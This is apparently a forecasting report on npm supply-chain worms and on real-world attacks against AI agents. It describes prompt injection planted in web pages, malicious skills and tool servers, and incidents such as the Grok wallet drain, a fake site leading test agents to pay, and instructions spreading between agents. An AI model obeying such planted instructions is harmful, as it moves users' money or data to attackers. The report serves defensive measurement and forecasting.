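The ChainDrop worm began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 430 packages. A Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), gave 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher package count on the same day. The totals may differ because some count packages and others count releases,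 and a worm can publish several releases of each package.

In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that npm's malware scanning had missed four new releases containing already documented worm code. By October, Trent (2026) was describing such worms as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

### How long malicious packages last

Ohm and colleagues made the first large collection of malicious packages from real attacks. They searched advisories and research blogs, found 469 packages on npm and other registries, and obtained the code of 174 that attackers had published between November 2015 and November 2019. About 63% of these came from npm. The packages were available for a mean of 209 days and a median of 67 days before anyone publicly reported them, and one was available for 1,216 days.

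These times are probably longer than those for malicious packages in general. Registries had usually deleted the packages, so the researchers looked for copies in mirrors and archives. They recovered only 29% of the npm packages they knew about, and those that npm deleted quickly were presumably the least likely to survive elsewhere. On the other hand, the collection could not include packages that nobody had detected.

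A newer study, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), found much shorter times. It reconstructed 12 attacks, from eslint-scope to axios, in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI, the Python registry. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days.

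The difference between 67 days and 3.1 hours is weak evidence of whether detection has improved, because the studies covered different kinds of attack. Most of Ohm and colleagues' packages had lookalike names and probably few users. Santos-Grueiro's were mostly popular packages, so many people could notice something wrong, and the attacks were prominent enough for someone to write them up. Obscure packages can still last for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

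### What inflates the counts

The largest counts of malicious packages come from Sonatype, a company that sells protection against them. It found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* says that more than 99% of that year's malware was on npm. For the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype (2026) reported 21,764 malicious packages, 75% of them on npm. That total is 81% lower than in an average quarter of 2025, even though axios was attacked on the last day of the quarter.

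Much of the 2025 total was spam. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes packages that automatically published more packages to earn cryptocurrency from tea.xyz, a scheme that rewards open-source developers. They flooded the registry but did not hijack established packages. If Sonatype counted them all, they made up about a third of its 2025 total. Without them, the first quarter of 2026 would still be 71% below the 2025 average, so they can't explain the whole fall.

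The same spam distorted the entry count in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-83130* (2025), an entry for one of the spam packages, is dated 11 November, and OSV's *MAL-2025-151353* (2025) is dated the following afternoon. If the numbers run in order, the database gained about 68,000 entries in a day and a half. AWS's *Security research* shows that the numbering for 2026 had reached only about 3,700 by 12 May.

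SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* wrongly said that people had downloaded the malicious packages 9.8 trillion times. That figure is Sonatype's estimate of all component downloads from four large registries, and almost all of those components are harmless.

Counting campaigns gives a more useful record. Santos-Grueiro searched GitHub's advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 for attacks on established packages, meaning those with at least three earlier versions that no advisory listed, and found 1,654 attacked packages. He then treated packages as one incident if at least three were first attacked within 72 hours of one another, which left 33 incidents. A forecaster can estimate how often attacks begin from the number of incidents, and how far they spread from the number of packages. Neither count measures infections, which would require data from the machines that installed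 the packages.

### Defences for publishers

Some of npm's defences make it harder to publish a malicious release, while others protect the people who install one. They have reached different stages:

| Defence | Status in late 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Required for maintainers of high-impact packages since 2022 | The hijackings of late 2021 |
| Signed provenance | Optional since 2023 | General concern about tampering, with no single npm attack behind it |
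| Trusted publishing | Optional since July 2025 | Thefts of long-lived tokens |
| Waiting periods | Default in pnpm since April 2026 and Dependabot since July 2026, optional in npm | The hijackings and worms of 2025 and 2026 |
| Limits on install scripts | Default in pnpm since January 2025 and npm since July 2026 | Repeated attacks through install scripts, including the worms |

Two-factor login requires a code or device as well as a password. npm had offered it since 2017, but GitHub did not announce that it would become mandatory until November 2021, less than two weeks after the attacks on coa and rc. The requirement began in February 2022 with maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents, which are other packages that rely on them. By the end of the year, it covered maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents.

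In September 2025, an attacker used a fake npm site to trick a maintainer into handing over the two-factor code too. Tokens were another weakness, because some bypass two-factor login so that software can publish automatically. In half of the attacks Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the attacker had only a token. Under GitHub's plan, tokens that bypass two-factor login would no longer be able to change account settings from August 2026 or publish directly from around January 2027.

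Since June 2026, GitHub has also made influential accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The axios attacker had changed the maintainer's email address, so this restriction might have given the maintainer time to respond.

Signed provenance is a record of which project and automated process built a release. npm introduced it in 2023, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Among packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51% of popular ones and 26% of a random selection. A release without provenance can be a warning sign if earlier releases had it, but someone has to check for the change. pnpm, an alternative package manager that uses the npm registry, has offered an optional check since November 2025.

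Santos-Grueiro tested this check on the 41 malicious releases and found that it would have flagged 17. In 15 of those cases, the attackers could have avoided detection by adding evidence of their own. The check also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. A single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of these failures.

Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token. A project registers its automated publishing process with npm, and the process then uses short-lived credentials to publish releases. npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025, and GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) announced that maintainers could set it up for many packages at once. But setting it up does not necessarily disable older ways of publishing. Halborn's *Explained the Axios hack March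 2026* says axios already used trusted publishing when the attacker published with a stolen long-lived token.

It also can't help if attackers control the project. ChainDrop's first malicious releases went through keyv's normal publishing process and carried valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, reports that GitHub has since made a configuration expire if nobody successfully publishes with it within 48 hours.

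Staged publishing, an optional feature available since May 2026, deals with stolen projects and tokens more directly. An automated process can submit a release, but it becomes public only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. GitHub has introduced a token that can submit releases for approval but can't publish them (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026).

### Waiting periods and install scripts

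With a waiting period, the installing program ignores releases younger than a set age, in the hope that someone will find any malicious code first. Waiting periods were originally meant to avoid broken software. Tanaka and colleagues trace the idea to 2019, when the update bot Renovate added a delay because authors could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of publishing it. Security became the main reason for waiting periods in 2025.

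Santos-Grueiro's data suggest that even a short wait works against hijacked packages. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. This assumes that people would have discovered the attacks just as quickly if most users had been waiting, which is reasonable where security companies scan new releases, but less so where the first victims report the attack. A wait also doesn't stop a package that stays undetected for years, and it can delay urgent fixes unless the program makes an exception for them.

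Few projects used a waiting period while it was optional. Tanaka and colleagues found 1,462 active projects with a working Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Only 135 (9%) adopted Dependabot's waiting period between July 2025, when it was introduced, and the end of April 2026. Adoption rose most in March and April, around the time of the axios attack, though the researchers could not say whether the attack caused the rise. Some of the other projects may have used a waiting period in a different tool.

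On 28 April 2026, pnpm 11 began waiting one day by default before accepting a new release, although it still accepts a newer one if no older release fits the project's requirements. Dependabot followed in July with a three-day wait for ordinary updates and none for security fixes. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, found that npm, Yarn and tools for several other programming languages had added similar settings by early September. He also mentions an attack in which an old version of pnpm ignored the waiting-period setting because it did not recognise it. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise.

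npm ran install scripts by default, though developers could turn them off. pnpm, an alternative to npm, began blocking them by default in version 10 on 7 January 2025, less than three weeks after attackers hijacked the build tool Rspack. On the day of the axios attack, Nesbitt (2026) pointed out in *npm's defaults are bad* that pnpm and Bun, another alternative, blocked the scripts by default while npm did not. npm 12 made the same change 18 months after pnpm. GitHub described the scripts as the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026).

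Blocking install scripts would have stopped many earlier attacks, at least temporarily. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 56% of malicious packages acted during installation and 43% acted when a program used them. Attackers can switch from one method to the other, just as macro attackers moved to other file types.

A new default also protects only people who install the version that includes it. ChainDrop ran through an install script and spread four weeks after npm 12 came out, presumably because many developers and automated systems still used an older version.

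### Milestone dates

The date of the first attack in the wild may be slightly late. The longest-lasting package in Ohm and colleagues' collection, rpc-websocket, stayed undetected for 1,216 days. They last updated the collection in January 2020, so the package must have been published by September 2016. However, there is no confirmed victim from that time.

The first mass outbreak is harder to date. The attack on ua-parser-js probably infected more than 10,000 machines, but the Trust Wallet theft is the first with a documented loss of over $1 million. The defence dates refer to how npm's own program handles install scripts, because the two-factor requirement applies to publishers, not to people who install packages. Unlike macros and plug-ins, install scripts had an optional control long before they had a warning.

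| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: public demonstration | By March 2016 | Saccone's npm worm |
| Attack: first case in the wild | By July 2017 | crossenv and other lookalike packages |
| Attack: first mass outbreak or large loss | Probably October 2021, and by December 2025 | ua-parser-js by likely number of machines, or Trust Wallet by documented loss |
| Attack: routine criminal use | By 2025 | Sustained campaigns to steal credentials and cryptocurrency |
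| Defence: warning | By June 2026 | npm 11.16 warns about scripts that npm 12 will block |
| Defence: optional control | By March 2016 | A setting that turns install scripts off |
| Defence: on by default | July 2026 | npm 12 blocks install scripts unless the developer approves them |
| Defence: removal of the feature | Not reached | Developers can still approve install scripts |

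## Attacks on AI agents so far

Attacks on AI agents leave less evidence than attacks through npm, where investigators can usually find the malicious package and see how long it was available. The hostile text may be on a web page that changes a week later, and usually only the agent's vendor knows how many agents read it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on researchers' demonstrations, scans of web pages and skill stores, and a few thefts that became public.

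A demonstration shows that an attack can work on a product. An attempt is hostile content aimed at real users, whether or not any agent obeyed it. An attack counts as harm only if it had a victim. The counts below leave out accidents in which an agent deleted files or leaked data with no attacker involved.

### Demonstrations by researchers

Brodt and colleagues listed 36 attacks, dated from February 2023 to January 2026, on products built on language models. The early targets were mostly chatbots that could search the web. Later ones included workplace assistants with access to company files, and coding assistants that could run programs.

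| | 2023 | 2024 | April 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks listed | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Apparent demonstrations | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| Attacks on workplace assistants | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Attacks on coding assistants | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Attacks that moved on to another program, agent or user | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The list doesn't include who carried out each attack, but 35 of the 36 appear to be demonstrations by academics, security companies and others testing the products. They include EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

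The remaining case is Freysa, a public game in which people paid for a chance to talk an AI agent into releasing prize money from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. In November 2024 someone succeeded and received $47,000. Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first real-world financial impact of such an attack, but the organisers had invited people to try and so had agreed to the test. By the definition used for the older technologies, none of the 36 cases is a confirmed attack in the wild.

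The rise from 3 to 12 to 21 cases is also weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases to show how attacks had become more elaborate. A case usually becomes prominent because a researcher has found something new in a well-known product, so the number of cases depends on how many well-known products there are and how many people are testing them. Eight of the last 21 cases date from August 2025, the month when security researchers presented their work at two large conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON.

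The list also covers uneven periods, with 17 attacks in 2025 and four in January 2026. Four cases in one month are too few to justify multiplying by 12 and forecasting 48 for the year.

Some of the 36 attacks are also outside the scope of this forecast. In ArtPrompt, for example, a user disguises a forbidden request so that a chatbot will answer it, which attacks the chatbot's rules rather than another user. Only two cases involved an add-on, one a malicious tool server and the other a skill file. The list therefore mainly records what hostile text could make an agent do.

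Researchers have continued to find serious faults in agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and the memory that agents keep between conversations.

In October, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for companies that run their own agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that a single injection against one publicly accessible agent could compromise every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could read private conversations, copy the agents' code and steal stored credentials. They could also alter an agent's long-term memory to keep it under their control. Amazon's default settings had given each agent broad access to the others.

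A page that hijacks one agent normally counts as one success, but on a platform with this fault it could lead to dozens. A forecaster who counts attacks should therefore also record how many agents each attack reached.

### Instructions planted in web pages

Google looked for real prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2–3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers first searched for phrases common in injected instructions. They then used the Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by purpose, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless phrases quoted in articles and research papers about prompt injection.

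The researchers found pranks, requests that agents stay away, and attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few pages tried to steal data, and others told the agent to delete the user's files, though the researchers thought such a simple command was unlikely to work. They saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

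Google's repeated scans of Common Crawl showed a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where strangers can easily put text in front of an agent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attempts in the same week of April 2026.

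In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth researcher measured how common injected instructions are on web pages. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

The abstract gives a higher total of 15,300 instances from the same 1.2 billion addresses. The exact figure is 15,387, but 3,312 of these came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched those services for suspicious phrases, so those results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

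Most of the instructions were not attempts to rob anyone:

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some instructions had several purposes. The first group includes 157 instructions for the model to run a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database. Including these, only about 1% of the instructions were aimed at theft or destruction. Website owners had placed about 80% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, often to keep AI companies from collecting their content.

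A few sites account for much of the total, as they did in the spyware surveys of 2005. The 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl sample came from 285 sites. Across the whole collection, 54 templates covered 95% of the instructions, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. If one owner adds such a line to every page of a large site, the page count can rise by hundreds even if no more people are attempting attacks.

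Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the pages. Among those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injected instruction. This comparison can't show how much the number of such pages grew over the year, because the researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and so missed pages that had one in 2024 but not in October 2025. Some instructions do disappear quickly. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the instructions that had been in the pages' ordinary HTML elements.

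### How often models obey

The same researchers tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 different instructions, converted the page containing each one into four formats and asked 13 models to summarise every version, for 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Models | Trials | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% |
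| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 0.6% |

The highest rate, 8%, was for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows which parts a human visitor can't see, so a hidden instruction looks like part of the article. Models obeyed less often when they received the page's full code, but this was partly because many pages were too long for them to process. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still obeyed it.

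Together, the two results give a rough estimate of the risk from ordinary browsing. An agent that read a million pages from the archive would find injected instructions on about eight. Even at the 8% rate, it would obey fewer than one of these instructions on average, and any it obeyed would probably be harmless.

But criminals try to place their pages where agents will look, rather than at random, and they can test their wording on popular models first. The trials also involved summaries, whereas an agent may have access to tools such as a payment service. An agent shopping for software could therefore face a much higher risk than calculated here.

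### Attempts at fraud

Security companies have found pages with clearer criminal aims. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that the team had reported in December 2025. The page contained hidden text instructing AI ad reviewers to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported real-world attempt of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

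In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. The share aimed at destruction is far higher than in the study by Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 used data from its own monitoring, whereas the academic study mainly used a general web archive.

Unit 42 rated the severity of each attack by what the attacker seemed to want, because it had little evidence of which methods worked. A crude instruction to delete a database gets the top rating even if every agent ignores it. The ratings are useful for tracking criminals' aims, but they don't measure damage.

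In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two live campaigns. In one, a fake documentation site told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site also showed the payment options to human visitors. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a cryptocurrency investment tracker, told models to treat it as the official site.

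Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models made the $3 payment. Two other models accepted the fake DeBank site in some versions of the second test, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. The four models that paid are 15% of those tested, but this figure doesn't measure how likely an agent visiting the page is to pay, because a spending limit or a request for the user's approval could have stopped the payment, and most people presumably use some of the models far more than others.

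The payment scam has no confirmed victims. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, so Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks.

One of the fake sites in Zscaler's list also appears in Unit 42's list from four months earlier, so a forecaster who added up the companies' reports would count it twice.

Criminals have begun selling tools for indirect prompt injection. In late July 2026 Proofpoint reported that people on closed forums were developing and advertising such tools and services. It expected new methods in the coming months, including instructions in calendar invitations and malicious advertising. Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that discussions on the forums had moved beyond theory. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive gave a price of $150 per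 month.

An advertisement suggests that a seller expects to find customers, but it doesn't prove that the product works. People who rented exploit kits could attack browsers without finding flaws themselves. If the advertised tools work, the number of attackers could similarly grow faster than the number of people who understand the technique. No public count of sales exists so far.

### Malicious skills and tool servers

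Add-ons for agents are easier to count because stores list them. In September 2025 Koi reported a malicious tool server for sending email. Its first 15 versions worked normally, but an update then began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. Attackers had already used the same method with browser extensions.

Skills attracted attackers soon after people began sharing them. Three groups examined skill stores in early 2026, and their headline figures look very different:

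| Audit | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 of 42,447 collected | Flaws in 26.1% |

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found on ClawHub, the main store for the OpenClaw agent, to what appeared to be a single campaign, which tricked people into installing software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Without that campaign, the malicious share would have been 6 of 2,522, or 0.2%, instead of 11.9%. The higher figure therefore mainly shows how many listings one group could publish in a store with little screening. Nearly 10% of extensions submitted to Chrome's store were malicious, but the similarity may be a coincidence because one campaign accounted for so many of the malicious skills on ClawHub.

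Snyk, a software security company, published its audit a few days after Koi's. The audit covered ClawHub and another store, and Snyk counted a skill as malicious only after a person had confirmed it. By then, ClawHub may also have removed some of the malicious skills Koi had found. Snyk's lower percentage is therefore not evidence that attacks had declined.

The 26.1% figure is the share of skills in which Liu and colleagues found flaws, such as code that sends data to an outside server or requests more access than the skill needs. An honest author can introduce these flaws by mistake. A weather skill that sends the user's location to a forecasting service may also resemble one that spies on the user, and an automatic scanner can't always distinguish them. The percentage represents about 8,100 of the 31,132 skills the researchers analysed, though some reports apply it to all 42,447 they collected.

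Snyk's results differ greatly depending on whether one counts flawed skills or malicious ones. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it examined, or 37%, which is about 19 times the number it confirmed as malicious.

A malicious skill harms someone only if a person installs it, the agent uses it and the attack succeeds. As with npm packages, download numbers are only a rough guide to how often this happens. None of the three skill audits counted people who lost money or data, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of successful attacks.

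### Confirmed losses

Not all of the 44 harmful attacks in Kumar and colleagues' registry used indirect prompt injection. The best-known agent incidents show why the method matters.

| Incident | Size | How the attackers used the agent | Did outside content hijack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $100,000 | Gave it orders through its control panel | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 4,000 downloads | Probably hid instructions in a bug report | Probably |
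| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | $150,000–$200,000 | Sent a coded message on X | Yes |
| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Used an internal AI tool during a longer intrusion | Not established |

AIXBT is a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) describes how someone gained unauthorised access to its dashboard and told it to transfer about 55 ether. The bot complied because its operator's genuine instructions also came through the dashboard, so better protection against prompt injection would not have helped.

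The theft from Grok's wallet on 4 May 2026 is a clearer example of hijacking. Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X, and a service called Bankr had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet for Grok's account. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code that led it and Bankr's bot to transfer 3 billion tokens. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the token among those harmed.

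BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's founder as saying that nobody at Grok's developer, xAI, administered the wallet, which was controlled entirely through Grok's X account. About 80% of the money later came back, so the permanent loss was probably about $30,000–$40,000. The amount taken is a better measure of what the attack could do, because the thief chose whether to return the money.

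This attack has features of both direct and indirect prompt injection. The attacker wrote to Grok directly, as any user could, but Bankr's bot acted on Grok's posts, so the attacker's instructions reached it through another agent that it trusted. Forecasters who want to count only indirect prompt injection should decide in advance whether to include attacks that pass from one agent to another.

The Cline attack may have affected more users. People downloaded the unauthorised version of the coding assistant about 4,000 times before its developers withdrew it, though some were presumably repeat downloads. The hijacked agent, which sorted Cline's bug reports, was a route into the software supply chain, and most of the people affected were not using that agent.

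The Binance theft is thousands of times larger than any of these, so any estimate based on money lost would depend mostly on whether it is included. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers got into the cryptocurrency exchange by staging a job interview and tampering with software for developers, and then misused one of its internal AI tools. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance later rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with those engineers.

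The Binance theft is by far the largest loss involving a hijacked agent if the attackers planted text that misled the AI tool. If they instead used stolen access to give the tool orders, the theft resembles AIXBT, and the tool was one of many things an intruder inside the company could misuse. A forecaster should leave the theft out unless evidence emerges that planted instructions steered the tool. It is still sensible to calculate the forecast with and without the theft, since a court or investigator could later establish how the attackers controlled the tool.

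Among these four incidents, the largest confirmed loss from a hijacked agent is the $150,000–$200,000 taken from Grok's wallet, at most a fifth of the $1 million milestone for a large loss. Cline's 4,000 downloads are also well below the threshold of 10,000 machines or accounts.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

Macro viruses became common because each infected document could infect others. Researchers have shown that text can spread between agents in a similar way. Morris II, demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants include copies of its instructions in the messages they sent. In a second demonstration that October, instructions spread between agents working together. AgentHopper, which Brodt and colleagues date to December 2025, spread between coding assistants through shared code.

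The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes a more recent experiment by researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university. They simulated a team of six agents working on code. Each agent kept editable instruction files for its later sessions, and hostile text could spread between agents through these files. An agent that picked up the text could therefore still follow it after its original conversation ended.

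All of these were demonstrations, and none of the four incidents in the table of losses spread by itself from agent to agent. The npm worms did spread in the wild, and some of them infected packages that developers use to build agents. But they spread by running code and stealing publishing credentials, neither of which requires a language model to follow instructions. They belong in npm's record, and adding them to the agents' record too would count the same attacks twice.

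A self-spreading attack would change the forecast more than another theft of similar size. Attackers who plant instructions on web pages have to bring each agent to the page, whereas a worm uses its victims to reach new ones. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each infected agent reaches and how often those agents follow the worm's instructions. If each infected agent reached 20 others and 4% of them followed the instructions, it would infect an average of 0.8 new agents, and the outbreak would die out. At 6%, the average would be 1.2 and the outbreak would grow. A small change in how often agents follow such instructions could make a large difference to the number of victims.

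### Milestone dates

The first cases in the wild probably occurred no later than the dates given, but earlier attacks may have gone unreported. For installed add-ons, the date refers to a malicious tool server that was available to real users, although Koi named no confirmed victim.

Routine criminal use, which requires reports from four consecutive quarters, is the hardest milestone to judge. Unit 42 reported the advertising scam in the last quarter of 2025 and further attempts at fraud in the first quarter of 2026. The Grok theft came in the second quarter and Zscaler's two campaigns in the third. Agents that read outside content had arguably reached the milestone by July 2026 if attempts count, but not if each quarter needs a confirmed victim.

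| Attack milestone | Agents that read outside content | Agents with installed skills or tool servers |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | February 2023: Greshake and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat | By April 2025: a malicious tool server that could steal conversations |
| First case in the wild | Probably February 2026: Cline. By May 2026: Grok and Bankr | Probably by September 2025: the email tool server |
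| First mass outbreak or large loss | Not confirmed, unless evidence emerges that planted instructions steered Binance's AI tool | Not confirmed |
| Routine criminal use | Arguably July 2026, if attempts count | Not established |

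## Estimating how fast attacks on agents will grow

The number of successful attacks on agents in a year is the product of three quantities:

harm = exposure × attempts per unit of exposure × chance that an attempt succeeds

For agents that read outside content, exposure could be measured by the number of tasks they perform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents perform 100 million tasks in a year, meet 50 hostile instructions per million tasks, and do damage by obeying 2% of them. That would be 5,000 attempted attacks in the year, 100 of them successful.

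The three quantities are better forecast separately because different people control them. Users and employers decide how much work to give agents, attackers decide how much hostile text to plant, and developers largely determine how often that text works. The quantities can therefore move in opposite directions, as they did for office PCs in the last two ICSA virus surveys. The table combines the rates from those surveys with figures for "disasters", meaning incidents that infected at least 25 machines at once or did significant damage. These come from ESJ's *Security Managers Report Virus Problem Worse* (2004) and iTnews' *Virus attacks, recovery costs increase*.

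| Measure | 2003 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per 1,000 machines a month | 201 | 392 | +95% |
| Infections per 100 encounters | 54 | 30 | −45% |
| Infections per 1,000 machines a month | 108 | 116 | +7% |
| Sites reporting a disaster | 92 | 112 | +22% |
| Recovery cost per disaster | Almost $100,000 | $130,000 | About +30% |

Suppose a forecaster had predicted the rise in encounters exactly but assumed that the same share would succeed. The forecast for 2004 would have been 211 infections per 1,000 machines, almost twice the real number. Part of the reason is that blocked email attachments counted as encounters, so a flood of blocked worms raised the first row of the table without raising the third. Disasters and their costs grew at yet another pace. (iTnews reported the increase in disasters as 12%, but a rise from 92 to 112 is 22%.)

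These rates are per 1,000 PCs, so they don't account for growth in the number of PCs. If that number had also grown by 10%, total infections would have risen by about 18%.

### Fitting curves to the infection surveys

The simplest way to forecast a series is to fit a curve to it and extend the curve. An exponential curve grows by the same factor every year. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is *y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))), where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *m* is the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling.

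ICSA reported 10 infections per 1,000 PCs a month in 1996 and 21 in 1997. BBC figures of 103 for 2001 and 105 for 2002 fill a gap later in the series. The table compares some of the later rates with forecasts that people could have made at the time, and with a logistic curve fitted afterwards to all nine years.

| Survey year | Actual rate | Straight line from 1996–97 | Exponential from 1996–97 | Exponential from 1996–99 | Logistic, fitted afterwards |
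|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 32 | 32 | 44 | – | 41 |
| 1999 | 80 | 43 | 93 | – | 71 |
| 2000 | 91 | 54 | 194 | 143 | 94 |
| 2001 | 103 | 65 | 408 | 279 | 104 |
| 2004 | 116 | 98 | 3,782 | 2,054 | 110 |

The infection rate doubled between 1996 and 1997, so a forecaster in 1997 might have expected it to keep doubling. That forecast would have been too high in 1998, fairly close in 1999 and far too high afterwards, reaching almost four infections per PC every month by 2004. A more cautious forecaster who added 11 a year to the rate would have been exactly right in 1998 but would have missed almost half of the infections in 1999.

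A real forecaster in 1997 would have done worse, because NCSA (later ICSA) had announced a rate of about 33, not 21. Extrapolating the growth from 10 to 33 gives more than one infection per PC per month by 2000.

Adding two more years of data didn't improve the forecast much. An exponential fitted to the four surveys from 1996 to 1999 grows by a factor of 1.95 a year. It overshoots by 57% in the first year it forecasts and by a factor of 18 in 2004.

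The logistic curve fits well, with a ceiling of about 110 and a midpoint in mid-1998, and comes within about 9 of every point. An exponential fitted to the same nine years does much worse, giving 43 for 1999 and 182 for 2004. But nobody could have found the right logistic curve in 1999, because the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about where it will level off. Curves with ceilings of 200 and 1,000 both come within about 8 of each of the first four points, but they forecast 194 and 712 for 2004.

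The good fit may also be partly luck. The rate rose by 11 or 12 encounters per 1,000 machines in every year up to 2001 except 1999, when it rose by 48. IT World Canada described the trend as about 12 more encounters per 1,000 machines each year, and Datamation's mistaken figure of 12% a year probably comes from that. The series therefore looks like a straight line with one large jump, which email worms probably caused. Nothing in the figures for 1996 to 1998 pointed to that jump.

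The published figures are inconsistent. OODA Loop's *Computer Viruses Slowed but Not Contained* (2003) gave 113 for the survey that the BBC put at 105. It also reported 1.2 million incidents on 900,000 machines over 18 months, or only 74 per 1,000 machines a month. Using 113 instead of 105 raises the fitted ceiling from 110 to about 113, so the difference between the two figures matters much less than the choice of curve.

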